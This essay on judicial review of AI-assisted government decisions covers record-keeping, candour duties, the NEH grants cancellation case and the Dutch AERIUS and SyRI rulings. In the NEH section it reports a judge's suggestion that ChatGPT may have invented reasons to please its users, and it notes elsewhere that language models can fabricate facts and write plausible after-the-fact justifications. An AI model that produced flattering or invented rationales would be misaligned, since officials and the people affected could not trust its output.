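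Public bodies sometimes breach the duty of candour. In *Citizens UK* (2018), the Home Office had used a fast procedure to decide whether unaccompanied children seeking asylum could move from France to Britain. It sent the French authorities brief reasons in a spreadsheet. The French asked for fuller reasons, and British officials refused, partly because these might lead to legal challenges. The High Court judge did not know this when he ruled. The Court of Appeal, which saw the evidence later, found "a serious breach of the duty of candour and co-operation", though not necessarily bad faith. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically studied how well public bodies comply.

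A body may also disclose a document with the names blacked out. In *IAB* (2024), the Court of Appeal rejected the government's routine practice of removing junior civil servants' names from documents it disclosed in judicial reviews. If the office removed the caseworker's name from the decision log, the driver's lawyer could not check whether the caseworker had authority to refuse the claim. The office could still ask to withhold a name for a specific reason, such as a threat to someone's safety.

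Judges can order a body to disclose particular documents, but they do so sparingly, and applications made before a case begins seldom succeed. Many claimants therefore ask for policies and statistics under freedom of information law, and for their own records under data protection law. The driver could get his score through a data protection request, but the office normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. By then his three months to seek judicial review may have run out.

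Secrecy can itself make a decision unlawful. In *Ames* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency used a calculator to work out what it would pay a defendant's barristers but refused to disclose the calculator. The High Court called the refusal "untenable" and held that the agency's offer was invalid. In *Eisai* (2008), the body that advises the National Health Service on medicines gave a drug company a read-only copy of its cost-effectiveness model. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a copy the company could run. A working copy lets the other side test how changing an assumption affects the result, which may not be clear from reading the formulas.

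British law gives no blanket protection to internal discussion. A public body can withhold confidential legal advice. It can also ask the judge to exclude a document whose disclosure would damage the public interest, and the judge weighs that damage against the needs of justice. If a contractor wants to protect its source code, the judge can restrict the code to a "confidentiality ring" of named lawyers and experts, which could include the driver's expert but would exclude the driver.

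A public body cannot disclose records it did not keep. Under the scheme that let EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit, software searched tax and benefits records for signs that an applicant had lived in the country. Tomlinson and colleagues report that the Home Office did not keep records of these checks, so nobody could audit how they had produced a particular result.

### The right of access and trade secrets in the EU

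The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found that the agency had told her too little, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute went to the EU court.

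The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the benefits office could tell the driver that without the irregular deposits his score would have been 61 instead of 82, below the high-risk threshold of 70.

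Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting it may see. The GDPR also applies to most of the work of public bodies, so those that use suppliers' software are in much the same position. A benefits office, for example, could not refuse an explanation merely because its contractor objected.

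This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the benefits office would say that a caseworker decided. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The driver could make a similar argument, but he would need evidence of how often caseworkers departed from high scores.

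The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in certain decisions, even if an official made the final decision. This right will probably matter little for benefits systems before December 2027. Neither right would entitle the driver to the approval file or the week 5 alert, so he would have to seek those through the ordinary procedure of his national courts.

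### The American administrative record

American courts review an agency's decision on the administrative record, which should contain everything the decision-makers considered, "directly or indirectly". The agency compiles the record, and judges generally presume that it has done so properly.

A claimant who thinks the record omits material that the decision-makers considered can ask the judge to order the agency to complete it. Discovery lets the claimant demand other documents and question witnesses under oath. In cases decided on the administrative record, judges usually allow discovery only when there is strong evidence of bad faith or when they cannot otherwise tell why the agency acted.

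Completing the record can produce the evidence that justifies discovery. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered discovery too early, but it held that documents the government had since added to the record largely justified the discovery. Those documents showed that voting rights had played little part in the decision.

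Software makes it harder to say what an official "considered". A caseworker who relies on a score has probably never read the test results behind it, although the official who approved the software may have. A claimant can argue that the caseworker considered those results indirectly. The agency may reply that the record of one refusal is only that claimant's file. Caputo's proposed dossier would settle the dispute by making the system's documents part of the record. The week 5 alert is harder to include, because nobody who decided the driver's claim saw it.

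The agency can also withhold documents under the deliberative process privilege, which protects candid internal discussion before a decision. Without the privilege, officials might stop putting their doubts in writing. A judge can override it if the claimant's need is strong enough, but the claimant must first know the document exists. In *Oceana v Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record, and that an agency normally need not list the ones it leaves out.

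An agency might argue that AI output is privileged because it is only a step towards a decision. That argument seems weak if the output is a score that a caseworker treated as a fact about a claimant. It would be stronger for a chatbot's list of policy options that an official read and rejected.

### The humanities grants case

An American case decided in May 2026 shows how much can depend on whether an agency produces a complete record. Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support scholarship, museums and public education. Its chair can award grants, normally after outside experts and then a council of presidential appointees review the applications. The agency rarely cancelled grants. One senior official who had worked there for roughly two decades could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, each because the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

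In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received letters ending grants worth over $100 million in total. The letters carried the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald. They mentioned the president's agenda and the agency's priorities but gave no reason for ending any particular grant. Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and individual grant holders sued.

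The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the real decision-makers were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body with no legal power over NEH grants. In July 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon put the cancellations on hold because she thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim. She did not think they had yet shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority.

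### From 27 documents to 3,700

The government produced 27 documents as the administrative record. Judge McMahon later wrote in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the documents all came from NEH and did not show how the grants had been selected, who had applied the criteria or what information they had looked at. The documents also did not reveal that officials had used keyword searches or AI.

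The government maintained that it did not have to produce anything more. It allegedly refused to search DOGE's records at all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery, because she could not assess the official reasons for the cancellations without knowing whether they were the real ones.

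The government then claimed privilege over some of the documents and missed a deadline. In February 2026 McMahon wrote on one of the plaintiffs' requests: "Produce the documents now." The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more, with a list of those it was withholding as privileged. The original 27 were less than 1% of the total, although the documents produced in discovery may not all have belonged in the administrative record. McMahon concluded that the court had been misled about whether the first record was complete, and that the government had not searched for documents in good faith.

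The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned officials under oath, and the plaintiffs put videos of four witnesses on YouTube. The government asked for a protective order to remove the videos and restrict the use of unpublished material. McMahon had the videos taken down while she considered the request, then refused it in March. The Clearinghouse explains that the witnesses were officials discussing their public work, and that the government had not identified a specific and serious injury or shown that an order would stop other people from causing the harm it feared. A supplier trying to protect its source code would probably have a better case, because it could point to a definite commercial loss.

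### What the missing documents revealed

NEH staff had begun by rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March 2025. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

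Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He required an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

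ChatGPT classified the digitising of old Boston Pops concert recordings as DEI-related, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also classified a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI-related, but not a project for veterans in West Texas. Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale". McMahon found that 1,057 grants were marked as DEI-related and cancelled on that basis alone. Only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived.

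Anyone who saw only the finished spreadsheet could easily have assumed that a person wrote the short reason beside each grant. McDonald received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had been used. Fox's working spreadsheet showed where the reasons came from, because it contained the question put to ChatGPT and its answers. An agency that logs only the final reason for a decision would leave a court with the same false impression.

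### How the records showed who had decided

The government argued that McDonald had made the decisions and DOGE had advised him. If so, the plaintiffs' case on authority would have been much weaker, because an agency head may take advice. The president's orders gave DOGE's teams only an advisory role. McMahon therefore had to establish who had actually chosen the grants.

| Evidence | What it revealed |
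|---|---|
| McDonald's email to Fox, 1 April 2025 | He asked DOGE to spare grants with no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision" |
| Cavanaugh's testimony | He and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation |
| The lists of grants to cancel and keep | Fox prepared them, and McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived |
| The cancellation letters | DOGE staff drafted them and sent them from outside NEH's email system |
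| The signature on the letters | McDonald did not type it, and presumed that DOGE staff had |
| NEH officials' emails to grant holders | The director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision" |

McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". A judge does not normally choose between conflicting accounts on a motion for judgment without a trial. But McMahon, who called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf", held that his statement did not create a genuine dispute because the documents from the time, and much of his own testimony, contradicted it so clearly.

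She ruled that the DOGE officials had acted beyond their legal powers (*ultra vires*) and that the cancellations had no legal effect. Ten months earlier, without these documents, she had not been persuaded that the same argument was likely to succeed.

A chain of responsibility that recorded only the name on each letter would have identified McDonald more than 1,400 times. The role and authority fields would also have looked correct, because he was the acting chair. Ordinary correspondence about how the decisions were being made revealed the truth. If McDonald had made his request by telephone, the judge would have had to rely more heavily on the two men's memories.

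### ChatGPT and the constitutional rulings

The ruling that officials had no power to cancel the grants did not depend on AI, because the cancellations would have been just as unlawful if the officials had written every reason themselves. The use of ChatGPT mattered more to two constitutional rulings, which rest on separate grounds.

On free speech, McMahon held that the government could not withdraw awarded grants on the grounds that it associated them with DEI or the Biden administration. NEH grants pay for scholars and institutions to express their own ideas, not to deliver a government message. On equal protection, she found that officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Both rulings would stand even if McDonald, the chair, had personally chosen every grant to cancel, because she could not lawfully use those criteria either.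 The ruling on authority would also stand whatever criteria DOGE had used.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers as their reasons. The government could not identify one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

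In his testimony, Fox had also endorsed some of ChatGPT's answers. He agreed that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". The government would therefore have had to defend Fox's reasoning even if it could have disowned ChatGPT's.

McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have invented reasons to please its users. Nobody appears to have tested this, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants. Her ruling does not depend on this suggestion, because the officials were responsible for the answers they adopted, whatever had produced them. It is less clear whose reasons a judge should examine when an official reads an AI tool's answer, checks the file and independently reaches the same conclusion. The judge would need a record of that check to decide.

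### What the ruling ordered and whether it will last

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from ending the same grants on similar grounds. Her order covers nearly everyone who lost a grant in the mass cancellation, including people who had not sued. It does not require the government to pay any money immediately.

McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. In emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and could not have given the plaintiffs the orders they wanted. McMahon held that this did not prevent her from ruling on the constitutional claims or on DOGE's lack of authority. An appeal court might disagree, and jurisdiction is probably the government's best ground for appeal.

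The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) announced the ruling on the day it came out and did not mention a government appeal. The government still had 60 days to file one, so a lawyer relying on the decision should check the court's docket first. The plaintiffs already had a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with a hearing set for 29 May 2026.

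## How judges use the records to test legality

A document can embarrass a public body without showing that its decision was unlawful. The emails in the humanities grants case mattered because they bore on whether the people who chose the grants had the legal power to do so. The delivery driver's lawyer now has the decision log, Approval A-17 and the week 5 alert, and has to connect each to a ground of review.

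### Which record proves which ground

| Ground | Records that would help the driver | Records that would help the office |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A statute that calls for an official's judgment, and a manual that leaves the decision to the score | An approval citing a provision that allows automation |
| Delegation | A refusal entered under a shared login | The caseworker's name and post, with the scheme of delegation in force that week |
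| Fettering | Instructions to refuse every claim with a high score | High scores that caseworkers rejected, with their reasons |
| Relevant considerations | A log showing that nobody opened the employer's letter | Reasons that discuss the letter |
| Rationality | An alert that nobody investigated | A recheck that found the usual number of errors |
| Reasons | An entry saying only "evidence considered" | A reference to the two deposits on page 3 of the bank statements |
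| Fair procedure | A refusal sent before he could explain the deposits | A letter inviting him to explain them, and his reply |

The driver needs to win on only one ground. His strongest is probably relevance, because the letter explains the deposits and the log shows that nobody read the letter.

Records matter least when a judge is deciding whether the office had the legal power to use the software. That depends on what the benefits statute means, and if the statute does not let software take part in a refusal, the decision is unlawful however complete the records are. They matter most on rationality, because to decide whether it made sense to keep using the software, the judge needs to know what the office had found out by then.

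Delegation and fettering are easy to confuse. A caseworker may have full authority to refuse a claim, which satisfies the delegation requirement, but still fetter her discretion by following a manual that leaves her no choice. A log entry with her name and post does not show whether she followed such a manual.

### *State Farm* and *Chenery*

American federal judges take their main test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). Regulators had required car makers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the rule because most makers planned to fit belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that this weakness in the belts did not explain why the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone.

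The agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It can fail by relying on improper factors, overlooking an important aspect of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis match these faults to known weaknesses of language models. A model that handles long documents poorly may overlook part of a file, and one that invents facts may produce an explanation that the file contradicts.

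A judge can sometimes spot such a fault without understanding the software. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to assess how much care disabled patients needed. The algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who read the patient's file could have seen that this reason was absurd, although the federal test would not have governed the case because Arkansas is a state.

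Improper and neglected factors are much harder to detect. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a hypothetical statute that requires officials to consider three factors. The agency can prove that it gave the model data on all three, but the model may put 99.99% of the weight on two. A claimant would have to rely on evidence about outcomes instead.

The other American rule, from *SEC v Chenery* (1943), is that a court may judge an agency only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It based its refusal on earlier court decisions, which did not support it, and the Supreme Court would not uphold the refusal on other grounds. The commission then refused again, based on its own experience of reorganisations,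 and the court upheld that refusal in 1947.

*Chenery* matters for AI because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, at any time. If the benefits office asked a model eight months later to explain why the driver was refused, the answer would be an after-the-fact reason, however well it fitted the file.

An explanation that the software produced on the day of the decision is harder to judge. It passes the timing test, but the factors it lists may not be the ones that produced the score. Caputo suggests checking such an explanation against the documents in the record and the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the software attributed the driver's score of 82 to the irregular deposits, an expert could remove the deposits and run the claim again. If the score stayed at 82, that would show the explanation was wrong.

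### *Vavilov* and justified reasons

Canadian judges follow *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The registrar cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of representatives and employees of foreign governments. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the cancellation was unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong legal indications that the exception applied only to children of people with diplomatic immunity.

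Under *Vavilov*, a reasonable decision follows a coherent line of reasoning, and the facts and the law must be able to support it. Where officials have to give reasons, those reasons must justify the outcome, and it isn't enough that somebody could have justified it. Officials need not answer every argument, but they must explain more when the decision could seriously harm the person it affects.

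A bare score would fail this test. A score of 82 means only that the driver's claim resembles claims in which people had understated their income. To conclude that he understated his, the caseworker needs a fact about him, such as a deposit missing from his claim form, and then has to address the letter that explains the deposit. If he stands to lose his home, she should also show that she understood this.

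Some decisions come with no reasons because the law does not require any. Under *Vavilov*, the judge must then look for a rationale in the rest of the record and, if there is none, concentrate on the outcome. A fully automated refusal might be one of these decisions. The judge would have no reasoning to examine, so a claimant who received a wrong but defensible result could be worse off than one whose caseworker wrote down a bad reason.

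### AERIUS: assumptions nobody could trace

Three courts have ruled on systems whose workings they could not check. The first case, in the Netherlands, concerned nitrogen pollution, which damages protected habitats. From July 2015, officials granted permits to farms and other polluters under a national programme. They had to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each project would deposit. An environmental group challenged six permits for farms in the province of North Brabant.

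In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest general administrative court, warned that partly automated decisions of this kind could be a "black box" to the people affected. Objectors who could not see what a permit was based on would be at an unfair disadvantage in court. The judges therefore required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. This was meant to let objectors have an expert check them and let a court test the permits. Benhadi (2019) complained in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* that legal journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but ignored this part of them.

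The judges then checked individual assumptions. The programme relied on a predicted fall in nitrogen deposits by 2030, with about four-fifths of it coming from existing policies. But the measured concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The province said the calculations allowed for this, but the judges found no document that showed how.

Another assumption was economic growth of 2.5% a year, which the programme described as a safety margin. The judges could verify from official forecasts that 2.5% was a high estimate, so they rejected the objectors' complaint that it might be too low. But the programme did not state how much growth it expected, so nobody could work out how large the margin was.

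The objectors also feared that farmers would move animals closer to the protected bogs. The province replied that AERIUS took this into account because it used data on actual barns. The judges could not find this in the factsheets published with the software and did not accept the province's assurance alone.

The judges did accept some of the province's answers. Inspectors had found in 2011 and 2012 that 59% of farms were breaking the rules on air scrubbers, which remove ammonia from barns, but the judges were satisfied that new rules on electronic checks dealt with this. They didn't need to read the code in any of these disputes. They took an assumption that mattered to the result and looked for the document that supported it, which a judge with no technical training can do.

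The judges also held that a plan to monitor the effects and adjust later could not replace certainty beforehand. This may not apply to benefits cases, because European habitats law forbids a permit while reasonable doubt remains about the damage. The point about an unfair disadvantage in court does apply to the driver, who is in the same position as the objectors.

The court also referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which answered them in November 2018, according to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019). The Dutch judges then ruled that permits could not be based on the programme, relying on habitats law rather than the duty to publish.

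### SyRI: a risk model the government kept secret

The second case, also Dutch, concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined up to 17 categories of personal data to look for benefit and tax fraud. The software gave points for each risk indicator. People who scored above a cut-off could be the subject of a risk report, which the authorities might keep for two years without telling them. Civil liberties groups challenged the legislation behind SyRI rather than a decision about one person.

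The claimants described SyRI as mass profiling with deep learning, while the government described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The District Court of The Hague (2020) found that it could not assess the government's description, because the government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators. It had kept them secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges accepted, based on ministers' statements to parliament, that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the legislation would allow it.

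The government also said that inspectors had validated the model, but the judges had no evidence of how. At the hearing, the government confirmed that the authorities had used SyRI only in areas labelled as problem districts. The judges could not tell whether the system's safeguards prevented bias against poorer people or immigrants. Staff checked the results for false positives, but the judges thought this insufficient, partly because outsiders could not see how staff made the final selection.

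The court held that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify its interference with private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and it did not find that SyRI discriminated against anyone. It ruled that the provisions on SyRI did not bind the claimants or the people they represented. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

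The claimants won even though they never saw the model and the court refused to order the government to hand it over. A government that interferes with a Convention right has to justify the interference, so in this case the government's secrecy counted against it. The driver may not have this advantage, because on the ordinary grounds of review the claimant generally has to prove the fault, and the same secrecy could stop him from doing so.

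### Houston: scores that teachers could not check

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by "value added", a statistical estimate of how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test results. The scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and a poor evaluation could lead to dismissal (Loewus 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The district bought the scores from a software company, SAS, which treated its method as a trade secret.

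The teachers' union sued the school district. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), described the case as the first in its circuit about using privately developed algorithms to dismiss teachers. The judge could not check whether a particular score was right, but he could establish that the teachers were also unable to check. Courthouse News reports that he let the lawsuit go ahead because this might violate their rights. The district accepted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis for everyone and could change other teachers' results.

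The claim about fair procedure survived. The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissals, because the constitutional test of rationality allows governments to use crude tools. The driver's lawyer may likewise find it easier to show that the driver had no fair chance to challenge his score than to show that no reasonable office would have used it.

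No court decided whether Houston had violated the teachers' rights, because the parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed to limit its use of the scores, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union.

### Reviewing the paperwork while the system errs

The judges in all three courts relied on what the public body had published, explained or allowed people to check, and did not find out whether the software worked. Lawyers disagree about whether this is enough.

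*Machine Rulemaking* points out that an agency can usually describe how it designed, trained and tested a model, but that this description does not explain any particular output. In the note's hypothetical example, a model used by the Food and Drug Administration predicts that drugs with a certain combination of three features will harm children. Nobody knows why, but the model has done well in tests, so the agency makes a rule for all such drugs. A court that looked only at the design and testing would probably uphold the rule, even if this prediction were wrong.

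Judges already review complicated models, and the Supreme Court has told them to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The note argues that older models were easier to discuss. A federal judge who reviewed a forecast of Alaska's beluga whale population could consider whether its assumptions about killer whales were sensible, but could say very little about which optimisation algorithm an agency should have used to train a neural network.

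The Regulatory Review argues that courts should be slower to accept good procedure as a proxy for good reasoning when an agency has used AI. One reason it gives is that governments have to employ people but don't have to use a particular model. Another is that officials, unlike AI, swear an oath and have whistleblower protection if they speak up. The first reason is stronger, because a caseworker who uses software is still bound by her oath, while the agency chose the software and a judge can reasonably ask it to defend that choice.

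### Caputo's deference to audit

Caputo accepts that judges cannot evaluate algorithms and proposes that they rely on people who can. An agency would need independent verification as well as the Dossier before a court presumed that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. An agency that had skipped this work would face more sceptical review. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's evaluations had missed, but not by asserting that AI in general is untrustworthy.

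The objection about paperwork applies here because judges could confirm that the documents existed but not that they were accurate. Caputo concedes part of this objection and therefore proposes three sets of auditors: units inside each agency, outside bodies such as inspectors general, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. At the IRS, an inspector general discovered that test documents were missing, which supports using outside auditors.

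Even an honest audit can miss the driver's problem. Suppose auditors recheck all 12,000 scores and find 240 wrong, or 2%, and the software passes because the standard allows 5%. If 120 of those errors were about the 600 delivery drivers, the software was wrong about one driver in five. The Dossier's breakdown of errors would show this only if it included occupation as a category. A judge should extend the presumption only to what the auditors tested.

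The proposal's attraction is its low cost. American agencies already spend heavily on defending themselves against lawsuits. Caputo cites the Environmental Protection Agency, which took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. If an audit cost the benefits office £300,000 a year, it would cost less than £4 for each of the office's 78,000 claims. According to the article, the argument would be wrong if audits cost proportionately more as systems became more complex, because the Dossier would then just be another layer of procedure.

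### Minimum standards and rising scrutiny

Ascher and Lewis start from a more extreme use of AI, a 2025 DOGE proposal to use it to help abolish half of all federal regulations, with 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They argue that agencies must do more than approve what a model produces. An agency would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the answers and why it considered them reliable. Officials would also have to think about the problem themselves. Ascher and Lewis describe these requirements as a minimum but leave open how far they apply to more modest uses.

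The minimum requirement should be manageable for American agencies, because they already have to explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. It would expose an office that had checked nothing. It would be less effective against an office that had checked carefully and still missed an error, and an agency could have a language model write the explanation too. Review times are harder to fake convincingly, so the 12-minute review time is stronger evidence than any statement about careful consideration.

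Orbea and Froude propose in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that judges apply more scrutiny if Congress left the agency to make broad value judgments, if the AI did substantive work such as drafting a rule, or if the subject affected people's rights or safety. Judges would apply less scrutiny if the AI only retrieved facts or summarised documents for experts.

This would spare agencies from defending every minor tool at length. But the factors have no fixed weights, so a cautious agency might document everything anyway. A judge would also need a log of what the AI did before deciding how closely to review the decision, and agencies would have a reason to describe the AI's role as minor. The approach seems too lenient on summaries, given the errors that specialists found in the Home Office's asylum summaries. Under the third factor, though, the court would look closely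 at the driver's case, because the refusal affects his right to a benefit.

### Narrow tools and general chatbots

Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, thinks the key question is whether anyone has shown that the tool works for the task. An agency can test a tool that does one repeatable job by comparing its answers with known results or human decisions. An agency that proves its tool performs better than its staff may rely on it, and Coglianese thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

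Coglianese asked ChatGPT, a general chatbot, whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its ozone standard, and it confidently recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The agency could not lawfully adopt the lower limit on the basis of this answer. Nor could it test the chatbot's reliability against a track record of similar decisions, because it sets only one national standard for each pollutant. Officials would still have to compare the consequences of different limits, as they do now.

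This proposal responds most directly to the fear that good paperwork will lead judges to approve a bad system, because it requires evidence about the tool's results. It also places most of the burden on uses whose results are uncertain. However, the distinction between narrow and general tools is less important than it seems. A chatbot that summarises thousands of benefit files performs a repeatable task, and the office can check a sample of its summaries against the originals. A specialised model asked to predict the effects of a new law may have no track record. Judges should therefore ask whether the task repeats often enough for anyone to measure the errors.

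Even a very low error rate would not settle the driver's own case, because he is entitled to have an official consider his letter.

### Evaluations with conclusions but no analysis

Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* examines how AI could affect government contracts. US procurement rules let the official who awards a contract use other people's reports, but the decision must represent the official's "independent judgment" and explain the trade-offs. In Tillipman's example, an understaffed official receives a fifty-page evaluation from an AI tool, finds no obvious errors and adopts it. A losing bidder then sues. The record contains plenty of ratings and tables, but nobody at the agency can explain why the winner's better design was worth a higher price.

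Tillipman calls this a documentation paradox because the file gets longer while containing less human judgment. Government lawyers may then have to construct the reasons during the lawsuit, which *Chenery* forbids. Officials have always relied on teams of evaluators, but they can ask a colleague to explain and recheck a strange rating. They cannot do this with a tool if the supplier's licence hides how the tool weighed the bids.

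The remedy is to require outputs that an official can read and challenge. The tool should apply the published criteria, link each conclusion to evidence in the bid, and let the official revise or reject it. A judge could then trace a conclusion back to its evidence, which would help more than a general account of the model. To find an error repeated across thousands of cases, the court would still need monitoring data or an audit.

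Giving each bidder or claimant their own reasons also takes more work per decision. For the benefits office, the extra work would be modest. If caseworkers spent five more minutes explaining each of the 300 refusals in a normal week, that would take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. A judge could then presume from an audit that the software generally works, but still quash the refusal of the driver's claim because the caseworker never mentioned his employer's letter in the reasons.

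## What happens when records are missing, incomplete or wrong

Suppose the benefits office cannot find the decision log for case 20718. The delivery driver's lawyer says the caseworker never opened the employer's letter, the office says she did, and neither can prove it. In judicial review the claimant normally has to prove the fault, so the driver is at a disadvantage even though only the office could have kept the log. Legal rules differ in how much of this risk they shift to the public body.

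### The presumption that officials acted properly

American judges presume that officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The Supreme Court stated this rule, called the presumption of regularity, in *United States v Chemical Foundation* (1926). Courts also apply it to the agency's account of its own file. Currey (2024), in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims*, describes a strong presumption that a court should consider only the documents the agency submits.

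A claimant can rebut the presumption that the record is complete by pointing to specific signs that something is missing. An email that mentions a test report might be enough if the report is not in the record, but a general suspicion is not. In the humanities grants case, the judge ordered a complete record because of gaps in the government's 27 documents.

Currey found that American courts disagree about whether constitutional claims are also confined to the agency's record. If the driver alleged that the office had adopted the software to disadvantage immigrants while giving neutral reasons in public, the office's record would be unlikely to contain proof. Only some judges would let him look for evidence outside it.

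The presumption of regularity does not replace reasons that nobody wrote down. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park. The law allowed this only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and he had made no formal findings. The Supreme Court applied the presumption but said it did not shield his decision from thorough review. It refused to rely on statements officials had written for the lawsuit, and said the trial judge could question the officials if the record did not explain the decision.

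### *Trongone*: a record with almost nothing on five years

In 2012 Mary Trongone told the IRS, the American tax authority, that a company and its majority shareholder had underpaid their taxes. American law entitles some whistleblowers to an award if the IRS collects money because of their information. Her allegations covered 2004 to 2012, but she also asked for an award for similar conduct from 2013 to 2017.

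An IRS specialist noticed that her 19 pages of attachments included internal documents from a company where she had never worked. He returned the attachments as possibly "tainted", meaning privileged or unlawfully obtained, but sent her application form and covering letter to the auditors. The IRS refused her an award in 2023.

For 2011 and 2012, it could support the refusal with a record of nearly 900 pages. Those pages showed, for example, that it had identified the shareholder's unreported income five months before the auditors received her application. For 2013 to 2017, it had little more than an analyst's assertion that the auditors would not have used a tainted application.

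The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected that explanation in July 2026 in *Trongone v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (FindLaw). The judges wrote that the auditors had considered the form and letter for the earlier years, and that nothing in the record explained why they would have ignored them for the later ones. The court held that the refusal was arbitrary for 2013 to 2017.

The IRS had relied on the presumption of regularity. It had certified that the record contained everything its whistleblower office considered, and nobody had proved otherwise. The judges replied that, if that was so, the office could not have considered any material specific to the later years. They said the omission therefore "reinforces our conclusion" that the IRS had not adequately considered Trongone's claim.

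An agency that admits its record is incomplete can face a demand from the claimant for the rest, but if it insists that the record is complete, the judge can treat any gap as evidence of what officials failed to consider. For example, if a benefits office certified that its log was complete, and the log had no entry for an employer's letter, the office would struggle to argue that the caseworker had read the letter.

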